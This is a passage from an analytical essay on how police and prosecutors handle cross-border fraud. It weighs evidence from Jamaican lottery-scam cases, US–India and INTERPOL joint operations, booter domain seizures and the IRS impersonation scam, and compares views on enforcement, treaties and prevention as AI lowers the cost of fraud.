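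Police and prosecutors limit their backlogs by dropping cases, as Jamaican prosecutors did in Trelawny when 52 cases lacked forensic reports, and by declining to open others. The smallest known loss in the Jamaican extradition cases is $80,000, and prosecutors would probably require a larger loss if more large cases arrived. A country's backlog may therefore stay steady while more frauds go unpursued every year.

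### Complaints and cases

One case can cover many victims, so the number of cases need not double when complaints do. Indian police arrested six people in Noida who had allegedly cheated more than 600 Americans. In November 2025, police in San Diego arrested 19 people over an alleged network with more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims and losses above $40 million, according to the FBI.

Suppose ten groups each defraud 1,000 people, and every victim complains. Police receive 10,000 complaints but have ten cases to prosecute. If AI lets each group defraud twice as many people, complaints rise to 20,000, but there are still ten cases. Those cases may become easier to prove, since each has more witnesses. If AI instead brings in 1,000 beginners who defraud ten people each, police receive the same 20,000 complaints but have 1,010 cases to prosecute. Ten complaints about a beginner are also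 harder to connect than 1,000 about an established group.

### What large joint operations add

The FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations in 2025. Since 2022 the two countries have made more than 475 arrests in 27 operations. The main targets are call centres that pose as technical support or as government agencies. Americans filed 80,218 complaints about these two types of fraud in 2025, or roughly 458 for each of that year's arrests.

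That ratio understates how useful the operations are. If each of the 13 had stopped a network with 600 victims, like the one in Noida, they would have covered 7,800 victims, equal to about a tenth of the year's complaints. This estimate is probably too high, because the FBI presents Noida as a success story. At 600 victims per operation, police would need about 134 operations a year to match the complaints, though some complaints concern callers outside India, whom Indian police cannot arrest.

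Complaints about the two types rose by half in 2025, from about 53,000 in 2024. The operations did not stop the growth, though complaints might have risen further without the arrests.

INTERPOL coordinates much larger operations:

| Operation | Dates | Countries | Arrests | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAECHI VI | April–August 2025 | 40 | 32,835 | $439 million |
| Serengeti 2.0 | June–August 2025 | 19 | 1,209 | $97.4 million |
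| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025–January 2026 | 16 | 651 | $4.3 million |

In Serengeti 2.0, African police identified 88,000 victims, about 73 for each arrest. During HAECHI VI, police blocked 68,000 bank accounts. Both operations covered crimes besides fraud, including sextortion and money laundering from illegal gambling in HAECHI VI and ransomware in Serengeti 2.0. National police would presumably have made some of the arrests without these operations.

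After an arrest, the case still has to go through the courts, and neither the FBI nor INTERPOL reports how many of these arrests led to convictions. In Jamaica, according to police figures that Witter reported, there was about one conviction for every seven arrests between 2016 and 2023.

More recent figures from Jamaica are incomplete. In the first four months of 2024, courts convicted four people of lottery-scam crimes while 19 others awaited an outcome, according to journalist Livern Barrett's *Lottery scammers shift tactics* (2024). Two years later, police arrested 27 people and charged 11 in a four-month operation, according to the Jamaica Constabulary Force's *Anti-Lottery Scam Unit (ALSU) 'Scam Dun, Justice a Run Operation'* (2026). If both rates held for a full year, police would charge 33 people and courts would convict 12. The other 21 would join the backlog unless their cases ended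 another way, such as in acquittal.

INTERPOL also counts Notices and Diffusions, the alerts countries use to ask one another for help, such as finding and arresting a fugitive. The number of alerts about fraud rose by 54 per cent from 2024 to 2025, and by 40 per cent in the Americas and the Caribbean. INTERPOL cites this increase both as a sign that police are cooperating better and as evidence of how much fraud there is. Both may be true, but alerts are requests for help, so the increase does not show how many fugitives police found.

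### Whether punishment deters fraudsters

Prosecution could also discourage people from starting frauds. In a 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more reliably than the length of the sentence. In the cost model, by contrast, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity.

For example, a 1 per cent chance of six years in prison and a 6 per cent chance of one year both average about 22 days in prison. The research favours the second as a deterrent, partly because offenders often don't know the penalties and give little weight to a punishment years away. American prosecutions of Jamaican scammers, which are severe but rare and slow, are closer to the first. However, much of this research concerns ordinary local crime, and a fraudster who plans for months may think harder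 about prison than a burglar does.

#### Police action against attack services

Some of the best evidence on online crime concerns booters rather than fraud. Booters are websites that let customers flood someone else's internet connection with traffic until it stops working (a DDoS attack). Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and customers need little skill, so booters make attacks cheap and easy to launch, as AI tools do for fraud.

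In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domains used by booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that many other booters remained, and that one whose domain was seized came back at a new address where the researchers' old login still worked.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared attack records from several independent sources before and after the seizures. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of the fall, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Just over half of the seized booters returned, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. A second round of seizures in May 2023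 had no clear effect on attacks, and every booter involved came back.

Changing what people believed about the risk was cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

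The lesson applies only partly to fraud, because many booter customers are teenagers who wrongly think the service is legal. A lottery scammer knows there is no prize, so he would learn nothing from a warning that fraud is a crime. Warnings could work better on money mules, some of whom don't realise they are moving stolen money.

#### The fall of one telephone scam

A closer comparison is the scam in which callers in India pretended to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and threatened Americans with arrest over unpaid tax. After a three-year investigation, the Justice Department announced charges in October 2016 against 56 people and five call centres in Ahmedabad. The scam had more than 500 victims a week at its peak. By spring 2017 it had 30 or fewer a week, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2017) by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. A later report,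 TIGTA (2017), put the fall at 90 per cent.

Such a large and rapid fall is good evidence that enforcement can reduce a particular fraud. But the inspector general credited several efforts together, so it is unclear how much the charges contributed. The calls also continued, and IRS impersonation was still among the most common complaints to several organisations in 2017, according to the Better Business Bureau's *Sweepstakes, Lottery and Prize Scams* (2018).

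Callers then increasingly claimed to be from the Social Security Administration. According to the FTC (2019), Americans filed more than 76,000 reports about this scam in the 12 months to spring 2019 and reported losing $19 million. They had reported losing $17 million in the peak year of the IRS scam. The FTC did not establish that the same people ran both scams, but a call centre could switch from one story to the other with the same staff and telephones, and AI now makes it even easier to write a new script.

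### Looking for an effect in Jamaica

Complaints rose sharply during the first years of joint enforcement in Jamaica. Americans filed 1,867 complaints about Jamaican lottery fraud in 2007 and about 30,000 in 2011, the Jamaica Observer reported in April 2012. By then the American-led task force had opened about 400 investigations and made roughly 115 arrests. The increase doesn't prove that the arrests had no effect, because the scam was already spreading and publicity may have encouraged more victims to complain.

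The FBI's figures on lottery fraud cover a longer period:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,324 | $19.4 million | $3,600 |
| 2017 | 3,011 | $16.8 million | $5,600 |
| 2023 | 4,168 | $94.5 million | $22,700 |
| 2024 | 3,690 | $102.2 million | $27,700 |
| 2025 | 5,623 | $194.1 million | $34,500 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for 2015 and 2017 come from the Better Business Bureau and the later ones also include inheritance fraud. But the FBI received about as many complaints in 2025 as in 2015, while losses were ten times as high. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints rose by 52 per cent and the average loss by 25 per cent. Small frauds do not appear to have multiplied over the long term, although people who lose $35 rarely complain to the FBI.

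The figures cover callers from every country, so they can't be used to judge whether prosecutions worked in Jamaica. Costa Rica, for example, has also had dozens of lottery-scam call centres, and it doesn't extradite its citizens.

The FTC used to have a separate figure for Jamaica, which showed that Americans reported losing more than $38 million to fraud from the island in 2015. Over 95 per cent of reported Jamaican fraud involved lotteries or sweepstakes. Complaints that named Jamaica then fell, but the Better Business Bureau did not see this as a success, and police saw no decline in the scams themselves. Fewer victims were sending money straight to Jamaica because Western Union and MoneyGram had tightened their checks, and callers were hiding the Jamaican area code.

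Tracking newer payment methods could provide a better measure. Luhas Daniels, head of Jamaica's lottery-scam task force, told Livern Barrett that his officers had not seen scammers use Western Union or MoneyGram "in a while". Scammers were instead taking over victims' bank accounts and having debit cards shipped to Jamaica, where police had seized more than 100 in under four months. American banks could count how often elderly customers' cards are suddenly used at Jamaican cash machines. Each year, telephone companies could also trace a random sample of reported calls to their country of origin. If Jamaica's share fell after a wave of arrests while other countries' shares held steady, that would be evidence that the arrests had deterred scammers.

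Murder figures for St James, the parish that includes Montego Bay, are weak evidence about scamming, though Daniels cited a fall in murders there as a sign that the task force was succeeding. Murders fell sharply after 2017, but the government also declared a state of emergency in the parish in 2018, which gave soldiers and police wide powers. Murders then rose from 102 in 2018 to 187 in 2023.

### Three views of what to do

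One view is that the present tools would be adequate if governments paid for them and used them faster. INTERPOL comes close to this view. It mostly recommends better training for investigators and more police use of its existing databases, alerts and payment-stop system, although it also wants new laws against the malicious use of generative AI. Some of the delays in Jamaica support this view. One investigator complained to Livern Barrett that "we have to write to one hundred people" to identify suspects, and said the tax office was especially slow, which is a domestic delay that a treaty would not fix.

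Supporters of new treaties and direct access to data think the procedure is the obstacle. Agusman and Rosandry make this case for the UN convention, and the European Union's new evidence orders are based on the same idea. The argument is most persuasive where two countries have no treaty, or where a record will disappear before a formal request can arrive. It is weaker for the United States and Jamaica, which already have treaties with each other on both evidence and extradition.

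Others doubt that prosecution can ever stop more than a small share of fraud, so they think prevention has to stop most of it. Vu and colleagues lean this way on online crime, arguing that arresting individuals may achieve little in a competitive criminal market because it helps their competitors. They don't want police to give up, but they see the infrastructure that many offenders share as a better target. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a publication of the UN's crime research institute, describes the main result of recent crackdowns as "displacement rather than disruption". She wants governments to combine enforcement with prevention, protect victims, and disrupt the recruiters, launderers and hosting services that scam centres use.

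The first two camps disagree about what causes most of the delay. Governments could settle much of this disagreement by recording when each case enters and leaves each office. If most of the delay comes from waiting for foreign companies and courts, new treaties would help. If cases mostly wait for a local analyst, as they did in Trelawny, money for staff would help more. The Jamaican extradition cases don't settle the question, because the public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from waiting for foreign evidence.

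The dispute with the third camp depends on whether arrests reduce total fraud or only change its form. The IRS scam supports both sides, since arrests and charges probably reduced it but another scam took its place. Researchers would need to track total losses from all scams after a large police operation and compare them with losses to callers in a country where police did nothing. They would also have to account for AI, though Lucente notes there is no systematic evidence of how much it helps criminals.

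The third camp is probably right about the smallest frauds, which are rarely worth pursuing abroad. For large frauds the first camp has better evidence, at least in Jamaica, where cases have collapsed because there was no analyst. But prevention has limits too. When transfer companies tightened their checks, Jamaican scammers switched to debit cards. And if beginners have little chance of being caught and hardly any setup costs, they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

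### Many small operators or a few large suppliers

AI could create many small-scale fraudsters while making a few suppliers more important. A new fraudster can get a script from a chatbot but still needs names, accounts and a way to launder the money. Lucente reports that criminal syndicates increasingly sell such services to one another. INTERPOL describes scam centres in Southeast Asia that buy phishing kits from Eastern Europe and use launderers in South Asia.

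Suppose five launderers serve 1,000 beginners, 200 each. Convicting 20 beginners removes 2 per cent of them, while convicting one launderer leaves 20 per cent without one. The advantage lasts only until those beginners find another launderer, which may not take long. In the booter market, the two largest services, which accounted for more than half of all reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures. New, smaller services made up for much of what police had removed. Police would therefore do better to act against several suppliers at once, so that customers have fewer alternatives.

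Police cannot seize a downloadable AI model that thousands of people have already copied, so the model is a poor target. People who sell scammers the names of potential victims are easier to reach. According to the Better Business Bureau, Sanjay Williams supplied names to about 400 scammers from Jamaica, and American police arrested him when he came to the United States to get more.

Suppliers also have to deal with strangers, which lets police impersonate them. When police seized the booters in 2022, Britain's National Crime Agency had already set up fake ones that warned anyone who registered. The fake sites received 7,001 visits in two months, according to Vu and colleagues, though interest dropped after about a week. Police could offer fake lists of names or fake laundering services in the same way, provided they stayed within the law on entrapment. An established syndicate already knows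 launderers it can trust, but a beginner who found one online couldn't be sure it wasn't run by the police.
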